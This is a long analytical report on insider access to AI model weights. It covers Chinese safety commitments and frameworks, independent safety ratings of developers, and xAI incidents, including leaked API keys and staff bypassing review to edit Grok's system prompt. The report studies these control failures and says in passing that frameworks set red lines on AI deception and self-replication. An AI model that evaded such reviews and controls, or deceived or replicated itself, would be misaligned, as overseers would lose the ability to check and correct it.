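In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released an updated text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, compared the two versions in its *Special Edition* and found that the first five commitments had not changed. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, and a new seventh concerns international cooperation. An employee's use of an unrestricted model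 to help make a weapon would presumably count as such abuse, but the revision adds no control aimed at employees.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and translators choose one or use both. The word "security" in the new English title therefore does not signal a new concern with protecting model weights.

Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE also joined at the same time. They make phones, network equipment and security products, and none is a leading developer of frontier models. According to DGA Group's *AI Summer Update 2025* (2025), they signed the original December 2024 text, bringing the number of signatories to 22. The number was the same in January 2026, so Moonshot had still not joined.

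Eighteen of the 22 companies have disclosed something about how they carry out the commitments. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, counts 43 disclosed practices on a public website, including the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, methods for testing models and emergency procedures. In mid-2025, Concordia AI judged the summaries "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into individual companies, though companies may have added to the website since. CAICT suggests that tests and outside partners could verify the disclosures in future, which implies that such checks are not yet routine.

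### Access controls in CAICT's report

CAICT wrote its report with help from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, among others, so it is a reasonable guide to what the industry regards as good practice. The report recommends several of the standard controls against insiders, but mostly for models already in service. These include least privilege for the operating system of the cloud that runs a model, and multifactor authentication, encryption and detailed permissions for users of an AI application.

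The chapter on developing models covers choosing a design, cleaning the training data, training the model to behave safely and testing it. It has no recommendation on who may copy the weights. The nearest thing to a control on insiders is advice to train and supervise data labellers, mainly to keep their labels accurate and consistent. Better supervision might also catch a labeller planting bad examples.

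Some of the more relevant examples in CAICT's report come from companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it. China Unicom, a state telecoms operator, checks its AI systems for leaked data and abused permissions at every stage from training to retirement. Energy companies require the AI in some new power plants to include a check that nobody has altered the model. A frontier developer could use both controls, but CAICT does not report that any has done so.

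CAICT also observes that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, and that a small department finds it hard to coordinate a whole corporate group. A safety team in that position would struggle to revoke a powerful research division's access, let alone refuse a request from the chief executive.

### What is known about each developer

The joint documents are weak evidence of what any single company has disclosed, because its technical reports, security certificates or stock-exchange filings may describe controls that CAICT and Concordia AI do not mention.

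**Zhipu (Z.ai)** is tied with MiniMax for the most commitments among the eight developers, but sources conflict on whether it has kept one of them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Zhipu had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul and was putting it into practice. A month later, METR's list included no framework from any Chinese developer. Zhipu may have given the institute a document that METR did not know about, or one that METR did not think qualified. Either way, the institute's entry does not indicate that the framework covers staff access.

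The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Zhipu completed the institute's company survey in July 2025 and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. Insider controls matter most during a staged release, when some people can use the model and others are still waiting.

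**MiniMax** also had no published framework on METR's list, so it had not given the public explanation that the Seoul text envisaged for its promise to invest in insider threat safeguards.

**DeepSeek** signed only the Chinese commitments. Its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, came with an evaluation of how the finished model responds to harmful requests and to users who try to get around its refusals. The evaluation does not cover staff who hold the weights.

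DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so whoever downloads a copy has to control access to it. CAICT's report describes a failure of this control involving Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. When people used Ollama to run DeepSeek privately, it opened a network port without any authentication, so strangers could reach the service remotely, take sensitive material or shut it down. This is the report's most concrete case of unauthorised access to a model, and it did not involve DeepSeek's staff.

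According to CAICT, **Alibaba** manages risk throughout the life of its AI products, with requirements on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. Alibaba and **Tencent** each have a governance body for AI safety. CAICT covers these two bodies in one short sentence, after a longer account of the equivalents at Microsoft and IBM, even though Alibaba and Tencent both helped with the report.

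Tencent has published more about its security tools. Its Zhuque Lab built AI Infra Guard, which scans about 30 kinds of AI software for known weaknesses, and Tencent also keeps an inventory of AI components to track new flaws in them. These tools make it harder to break in, including for an employee who wants more access than the job allows, but they offer less protection against an employee who already has permission to access the weights.

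**ByteDance**'s signatory is Volcano Engine, which sells access to ByteDance's models, but a separate research team called Seed develops them. The commitments do not specify whether a signature covers sister organisations, so it is unclear whether ByteDance has promised anything about the people who train its models. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. How much that matters for insiders depends on whether the department can overrule the research teams, a difficulty CAICT raised about large groups.

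**Huawei** signed the Chinese commitments and helped write China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*, a general white paper on AI safety governance, in July 2025. The title page names twelve organisations, including Baidu, several security firms and three universities, so the paper is unlikely to explain Huawei's own rules on staff access.

**Moonshot** has signed neither text, so it has made the fewest formal promises of the eight. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for offensive cyber operations. Such limits usually apply to customers. Unless Moonshot extends them to its staff, an employee could still use an unrestricted version for these operations.

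In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division each a D- overall and DeepSeek an F.

### Stock-exchange filings

Four of the eight developers are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Alibaba and Tencent have been listed there for years, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026. Companies are expected to explain the main risks to their business in a Hong Kong prospectus, and once listed they must report every year on risk management and internal controls. Alibaba also trades in New York, where foreign companies have to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks.

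These filings could be more informative than a safety pledge. If a company's main asset is a closed model, an employee leaving with the weights is an obvious risk to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But the rules cover controls in general, so a company can satisfy them by describing its audit committee, data protection policy and confidentiality agreements, without saying how many engineers can copy a model or whether copying one requires approval.

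Developers that release their weights also have less reason to treat copying as a financial risk. Their investors may care more about customers' data, and their filings are likely to emphasise that.

### Two Chinese risk frameworks

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and released it in July 2025. Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Like the frameworks of American companies, it sets warning signs and red lines for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that humans do not control. A companion report tested 18 models for signs that they had crossed the lines.

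Thresholds like these measure only what a model can do, but they could help with insider risk if a company tied access controls to them, as Microsoft does with its risk scores. The framework also covers mitigation and governance, where rules on staff access would belong, but it is a non-binding guideline for developers. METR's December 2025 list suggests that no Chinese company had by then published its own policy based on the framework.

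The need for such a policy is growing. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A national standards committee, TC260, publishes the other framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The first version came out in September 2024 and the second a year later. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the release of the third on 14 September 2026. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about AI agents, automated cyberattacks and models that accelerate their own improvement. The framework includes separate safety guidelines for model developers, deployers, operators and users.

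State media presented the new version as more practical than its predecessors. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that companies should improve their internal management systems and build safety into every stage from design to retirement. A company could reasonably take this to include limits on staff access, but neither CNR nor Xinhua mentioned a specific requirement. An official from one of the regulator's technical centres told CNR that China most needed better testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. An insider or an outsider could cause any of these problems.

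The framework is also not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies. That gives companies a reason to follow it, but not to publish how they do so. Earlier versions contained measures too general to check. For example, the second version addressed the risk of criminals misusing open-source models only by proposing that developers and others do more to assess how security flaws spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this remedy "unsatisfying".

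### Why so little is public

Foreign readers miss some information because of the language barrier. The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's commitments lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", so someone searching for the familiar names might conclude that neither had signed. But many of the important texts are available in English. TC260 published its latest framework in Chinese and English, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* presents a translation of CAICT's report. Even Concordia AI's staff, who read Chinese, found the companies' disclosures generic.

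According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, several people in the industry argue that US restrictions on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less capacity for testing. That may be true, but a company needs hardly any computing power to publish a paragraph on who can access its weights.

Open release is a better explanation, at least for some companies. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) describe several commercial strategies built on open-weight models and conclude that government support has played a substantial role in their success. A company that gives its models away, as Meta did in its Llama years, has little reason to explain who can copy them. This explanation fits DeepSeek much better than ByteDance, which has kept its main Doubao models closed. It also doesn't cover access to models in the months before release, or to internal versions that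 a company never publishes.

Chinese companies may also tell regulators things they do not tell the public. CAICT describes a system in which companies register their algorithms and undergo safety assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists rules that require providers to report illegal content or misuse of their models to the authorities. Some of China's separate rules for data and cybersecurity incidents might cover stolen weights. Officials told CNR that the new framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

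Confidential reporting can be reasonable. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that American developers also give indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, and the EU's Code of Practice works in much the same way. But the Code lists its measures, so outsiders know what the EU asks companies to report about insiders. There is less reason to assume that Chinese regulators ask about the same things. Asia Society found in 2026 that they still concentrated on information security and on whether AI-generated content followed state rules. Their interests may be widening, since Concordia AI reported in September that the regulator had raised the risks of biological misuse and loss of control. Reporting to the government also offers no protection when the government itself is seeking access.

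The simplest explanation is that nobody has required Chinese developers to publish this information. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that, after issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration relied on yearly updates of the framework rather than hurrying to issue new binding laws. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter. A company with that attitude will write about insider access when a rule requires it, as xAI did after it signed the EU's Code.

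## How independent raters score these developers

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety, but their grades are not much help in assessing insider access. The raters rarely see more than the public does, so they mostly grade what companies have published. The protection of model weights also counts for little in the overall scores, and one of the most prominent ratings doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon.

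### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year, and the July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then grade the companies from A to F in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

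No indicator covers who can access a model's weights. The institute acknowledges that it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose them. Three indicators concern whistleblowing, which matters when an insider sees a colleague or an executive misuse a model. Another concerns how a company monitors and controls its models during internal use, but it addresses misbehavior by the models rather than by staff. Security measures also come up in the indicator on how safety frameworks treat risk.

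The table compares the July 2026 grades with those from the two previous editions, including the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Numbers in brackets are scores out of 4.3.

| Developer | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Governance, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | B+ |
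| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |

Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Neither change is good evidence about insider access. Meta's grade for its safety framework rose from D+ in summer 2025 to C- a year later, and reviewers praised its threat modelling. But the framework Meta published in April 2026 also removed its limits on who could access high-risk and critical models, so the higher grade doesn't mean that every part of the text improved.

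The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI published its first framework to mention insiders. That framework might have raised xAI's score a little, but the reviewers had larger complaints. They found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They also gave it a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

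DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back to F, although its scores in the two summers were only a tenth of a point apart. The institute also added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use. Small changes between editions therefore don't mean much.

#### How the index treats Chinese developers

The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they do not judge Chinese companies only by the voluntary documents common in the United States. This makes the grades fairer but harder to interpret. The institute says its ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the rules these companies operate under rather than their own leadership on safety.

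The 2026 edition does clear up one point: the institute now agrees with METR that Zhipu has no published framework.

Reviewers had trouble assessing companies that disclosed little. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Zhipu, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at either company. Both received an F for governance. That may be a fair grade for what they have published, but it doesn't show whether each company lacks a reporting channel or has one it has never described publicly.

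#### The company survey

The survey lets companies tell the institute things they have not published. The 2026 version had 35 questions, including sixteen on whistleblowing and three on internal deployment. Meta, Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered it. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, and xAI, for the first time, did not respond. Five companies also took part in the previous edition, according to *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

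One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the survey, so not answering would have counted against xAI regardless of what its staff do in practice. Its grade in that domain fell from C+ in summer 2025 to D in summer 2026. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is unrelated to model access.

The 2026 index contains little on internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute credited Zhipu with some "internal-deployment threat mitigation". That is more than Zhipu's joint commitments with other Chinese companies contain, but the phrase could refer to controls on the model rather than on employees.

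### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, covers Microsoft and Amazon as well as Meta and xAI. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers found no framework from a Chinese developer to score.

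The rules are stricter than the institute's. The researchers read only the frameworks, not model cards, research papers or other company documents. They gave 0% when a framework did not mention a subject and 100% for exemplary treatment, with five possible scores in between. A company that wrote that it "may" do something scored lower than one that wrote that it "will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

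Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54%. The rows below the total are among the most relevant to insiders. SaferAI uses "containment" to mean security that controls access to model weights and the systems that hold them.

| Subject | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic |
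|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 21% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 34% |
| Containment measures | 10% | 0% | 49% | 74% | 40% |
| Written goals for containment | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 90% |

Meta's total is higher than Microsoft's or Amazon's, but Meta scored much lower than either on containment measures. This is possible because SaferAI gives those measures only about 4% of the total weight (35% of half of a quarter). If xAI had published perfect security measures and changed nothing else, its total would have risen from 16% to about 20%.

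Some of the scores are also out of date. Meta earned its 75% for written goals partly by promising to limit access to a critical model to "a small number of experts", but it has since deleted that promise. This was one of the few times a rater rewarded a company for specifying who could have access. Microsoft scored 75% for how often it evaluates its models because it promised to do so every six months, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. xAI's 0% is now too low, since its later frameworks name some security measures.

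In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores, including the one for external audit, but could not tell whether xAI had changed its practice or only its text.

### One criterion, two companies

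Amazon's and xAI's scores differ most on whether a company has precisely defined its containment measures for every level of risk. Amazon scored 90% on this criterion and xAI scored 0%. SaferAI gives access controls and insider threat programmes as examples of containment measures.

For Amazon, the researchers quoted a long passage about computing, data protection and monitoring. Engineers "must be members of the correct Critical Permission Groups" and log in with hardware tokens before they can access any model systems or data. Amazon also names the encryption standard for stored model data. The researchers noted that Amazon's appendix lists many more measures over nearly three pages.

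The raters had two sentences from xAI, both from August 2025. In the first, xAI said it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. In the second, it mentioned security against people who copy a model's reasoning on a large scale. xAI did not describe any measures for doing either. The first sentence earned 25% on the separate criterion about goals because it at least describes an attacker.

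The researchers were right to score Amazon far higher on precision, but 90% is generous for a framework that never explains how security would change for a more dangerous model. They assumed that Amazon's current measures would also apply to models past its danger thresholds, while asking for more detail on those models. Anthropic got only 50% on the same criterion because it described its ordinary measures in detail but its ASL-3 measures only as outcomes.

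Anthropic had published a specific procedure for accessing the weights of ASL-3 models, which requires a second person's approval and grants permissions that expire. SaferAI did not count it because it was in a separate document. As a result, Amazon scores 74% on containment and Anthropic 40%, although Anthropic has told the public more about how an employee gets access to weights. Microsoft similarly got no credit for describing its insider threat team and temporary permissions in a report to the OECD, which was also outside the scope of SaferAI's scoring.

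Amazon earned much of its score for measures, such as encryption, that would do little to stop an insider with the right permissions. The criterion does not distinguish controls on authorised staff from defences against outsiders, so a company can score well by writing at length about its defences against outsiders.

### Other scorecards and comparisons

*AI safety policies*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's rapid review of what companies told the British government in 2023, gave Amazon 58%. The review found Amazon's reply short and less detailed than others, but considered its section on the physical security of data centres particularly strong. Amazon lost marks because it did not commit to outside audits or consider sharing more information with governments.

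*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F using seven criteria and 21 indicators. It includes sample grades to illustrate the rubric but does not use it to rank the companies.

METR compares the elements that twelve frameworks have in common, including security for model weights, but gives no scores. This is less convenient than a ranking, but readers interested in insiders can compare the companies' wording directly instead of relying on someone else's judgment of which is better. Like SaferAI's work, METR's comparison leaves out any company without a framework.

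Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, directly scores developers' openness. Its first edition used 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use a model. A company could score well on these without disclosing which employees can copy the weights.

Chinese developers get the least coverage. Concordia AI publishes risk indices for frontier models, but these don't cover staff access to the models. The Future of Life Institute's grades are therefore the main outside rating of governance at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and they rest on very little evidence about security.

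### Private controls and public scores

Under these methods, a company with strict controls it never discusses would score badly, and one with careless staff could score well if its framework is well written. Stelling and colleagues accept both points. They assess whether a commitment exists, not the quality of the process behind it, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results.

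The raters defend giving 0% for silence by saying that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They recognise that detailed promises expose companies to legal liability, but they consider that exposure part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. Their approach conflicts with the incentives in California's act, under which companies are safest making promises too vague to break.

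SaferAI also lets companies earn marks on containment without publishing details. A company could keep its controls confidential and still score well by committing to a strong process for having a qualified, independent auditor check them. This rule is sensible, because an auditor's confirmation would be better evidence than the company's own description.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

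Some companies filled in the survey and others ignored it, but they have otherwise given the raters few direct responses. SaferAI published its reasons and suggested improvements for each of its 780 scores, so companies can see what to write in their frameworks to score higher. Amazon does not appear to have revised its framework since. xAI has added security measures to its framework, but European law is a better explanation for this than xAI's score of 0%.

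SaferAI and the institute both ranked Anthropic first but gave it an unimpressive mark, and both found vague thresholds and weak independent oversight across the industry. Their agreement on frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. SaferAI has also disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it ranked third.

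The raters disagree more when one of them looks beyond the frameworks. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because Meta had made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Ratings on whistleblowing show the same split. Of the subjects on which a rater had evidence from outside the companies, this one is the most closely related to insiders. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for promising in its framework to protect staff who report breaches. The institute gave xAI an F for governance overall, and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. It judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta employee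 who discovered an executive misusing a model would probably care more about that record than about the policy.

The raters had no comparable evidence on access to weights. Neither SaferAI nor the institute inspected access logs or tested whether an employee could copy a model. An outside audit could supply that evidence, but no company scored above 25% when SaferAI rated their commitments to have outsiders verify containment measures. Microsoft scored 10%, and Meta, xAI and Amazon scored 0%.

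## What incidents at xAI revealed about access

Outside raters could not inspect xAI's access controls, but several incidents in 2025 exposed parts of them. Two people published working keys to the company's internal models. xAI said individual employees twice changed Grok's instructions without permission. The company also accused one of its first engineers of taking its secrets when leaving for a job at OpenAI.

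### Two leaked keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account making it. The model runs on the developer's machines and only its answers leave them, so someone with a stolen key can query the model but can't copy its weights. They could still do harm by using a model before the developer has finished its safety work, distilling it into a cheaper one, or extracting confidential information from its training data.

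The security company GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for keys that people have published by mistake. On 2 March 2025 it found an xAI key in a settings file from someone with an x.ai email address. GitGuardian automatically emailed that person a warning, one of hundreds it sent at the time, and nobody there looked further.

Almost two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys independently found the same key, which still worked, and posted about it on LinkedIn. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, including "research-grok-2p5v-1018" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought xAI had tuned some of the models on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data. GitGuardian chose not to investigate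 further, so the public doesn't know what the models would have revealed.

GitGuardian then spent hours looking for a security contact at xAI, because the company's website lacked the standard file that lists one. It emailed xAI on the morning of 30 April. Twelve hours later xAI replied, asking it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. Within a few more hours the repository was gone and the key no longer worked, about two months after the employee was warned.

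The second leak came on 13 July, when Marko Elez, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting project, published a script on GitHub containing another xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that the key gave access to at least 52 models. The newest dated from 9 July, the day xAI launched Grok 4, so its presence doesn't prove that Elez had early access. The script disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed him. The key still worked when the article came out, and xAI's revocation date is not public.

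It is also unclear why Elez had the key. He had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government. If he got the key in one of those jobs, xAI left it active after he moved on. If xAI issued it for his government work, the company gave him access to a surprisingly wide range of models.

Reports of the first leak also conflict. In May KrebsOnSecurity called the person responsible a member of xAI's technical staff, but in July it called the same person a DOGE employee. The x.ai address supports the first description, though the person could have held both jobs.

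### Scope, expiry and monitoring

One employee's key should not have given access to 60 models. Under least privilege, it would have covered only the models that person was working on, and few jobs at xAI can have required both an experimental Grok and a model tuned for SpaceX. xAI could also have made its internal models refuse requests from outside its network, so that strangers could not have used a published key.

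The first key also lasted too long. If it had expired after a day or a week, it would no longer have worked when Caturegli found it. Anthropic's permissions to access model weights already expire this way.

Monitoring is harder to judge. According to GitGuardian, anyone using the key would have appeared to xAI as the employee who owned it. To detect misuse, xAI would have needed logs showing where each request came from and someone to notice an unfamiliar location. No public evidence shows whether anyone misused either key, and xAI has not published a review of its logs. An outside company's free scanner found the first key two months before xAI acted on it. xAI could have run a similar scan on its employees' public code.

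GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker might use such access to "tweak" a model for their own purposes. The published accounts don't show that the access allowed this. A key that only permits queries can't change a model's weights, although some developers let customers train their own variant through the same API.

After the July leak, Caturegli blamed "a broken security culture". Two leaks are weak evidence for judging a whole company, and GitGuardian noted that every company leaks secrets. But ten weeks after xAI learned of the problem, the second key gave access to almost as many models as the first. xAI was either still issuing keys with very broad access or had not withdrawn old ones.

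### Changing what Grok tells people

A system prompt is the written instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Editing it doesn't require training the model or having access to its weights. It also doesn't involve moving large files, so limits on outbound data don't prevent it. The change affects everyone who uses that product as soon as it goes live. Unlike a loyalty trained into the weights, it is easy to undo, and easy to spot if outsiders can read the prompt.

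In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the edit after users complained, and Babuschkin told them it was "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). He also thought the system had worked, since anyone could read the prompt. This is a fair defence of openness, but users caught the change only after it had taken effect, and a second employee should have caught it before then.

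The other change came at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, such as one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but it did not name the person or explain how they did it.

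xAI then made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

If xAI's accounts are accurate, unapproved edits reached the public twice in three months, each made by one person. Either the company did not require review in February and introduced a requirement that failed by May, or it required review all along and two people bypassed it. A two-person rule works against this kind of insider only if the software blocks publication of any edit that a second person has not approved.

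xAI did publish the prompts, but readers have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and nobody outside the company can check the new review rules. As for the monitoring team, Grok was posting antisemitic rants and invoking Adolf Hitler by July, less than two months after the promise. That doesn't reflect well on a team whose job was to respond quickly to bad answers, but it is not evidence that another employee had evaded review.

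The promised checks also apply to employees who act without permission. Cheddar quoted a commentator who was more worried about "the people who are in charge of these algorithms". The February instruction protected Musk's reputation, and VentureBeat pointed out that he had previously amplified claims like those Grok repeated in May. Neither fact shows that he ordered a change, but if he did order one, it would presumably count as authorised.

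### The engineer who left for OpenAI

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. Most of what follows is xAI's account, from its *Complaint* (2025).

Li helped to train Grok and worked across the company's technology stack. In July 2025 he received about $7 million for shares he had sold. xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted logs to hide the copying. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a statement that he had returned everything. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from software meant to "detect and prevent" such transfers. It says Li then admitted taking the files, in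 person and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

By this account, xAI's monitoring detected the transfer but did not prevent it. No one saw the evidence for seventeen days, and by then Li had been gone for ten. xAI also complains that it let him leave "without any further investigation" because of his signed statement. Many companies check the recent downloads of staff who resign, especially those joining a competitor, and such a check might have found the copying before his last day.

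The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets but does not specify that Li took any. Bloomberg Government's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he was accused of stealing the "entire code base". Code is usually far smaller than the weights of a frontier model, so a limit on outbound data strict enough to protect the weights could still let the code through.

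#### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence to grant a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. The order did not establish that he had broken the law, and it was due to expire on 7 October unless the court extended it. Li also faced a criminal investigation, and the order allowed him to invoke his constitutional right not to incriminate himself in response to some of its demands.

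xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI in September 2025. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI, Courthouse News reported. One reportedly uploaded xAI's whole source code to a personal cloud account, and xAI accused another of copying files that included a recording of a meeting with Musk. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets" did not amount to misappropriation.

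In June the judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026).

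These rulings were about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li took the files. The court also did not reach the question of whether anyone had used xAI's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes such use as one of the hardest things to prove in a case about AI.

#### Two later lawsuits

X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued a former lead engineer in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reported that the company alleged she had downloaded 6 million lines of source code to USB drives. The code runs the X platform, so the case has little bearing on insider access to Grok.

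In the other suit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If that is true, colleagues who notice someone misusing a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

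### The frameworks in force at the time

Most of these events took place when xAI had published only its February 2025 drafts, which committed the company to so little that it could hardly violate them.

| Event | xAI's policy at the time | Did the event conflict with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes, February and May 2025 | February drafts | No; the security passage was about theft |
| Leaked keys, March and July 2025 | February drafts | No; xAI only intended to adopt standards against theft, and only for future models |
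| Li's alleged copying, 25 July 2025 | February drafts | No, for the same reason |
| Kim's dismissal, September 2025 | August 2025 framework | Perhaps, if his allegations are true and he was reporting a breach of the framework, because xAI had promised to protect staff who did so |

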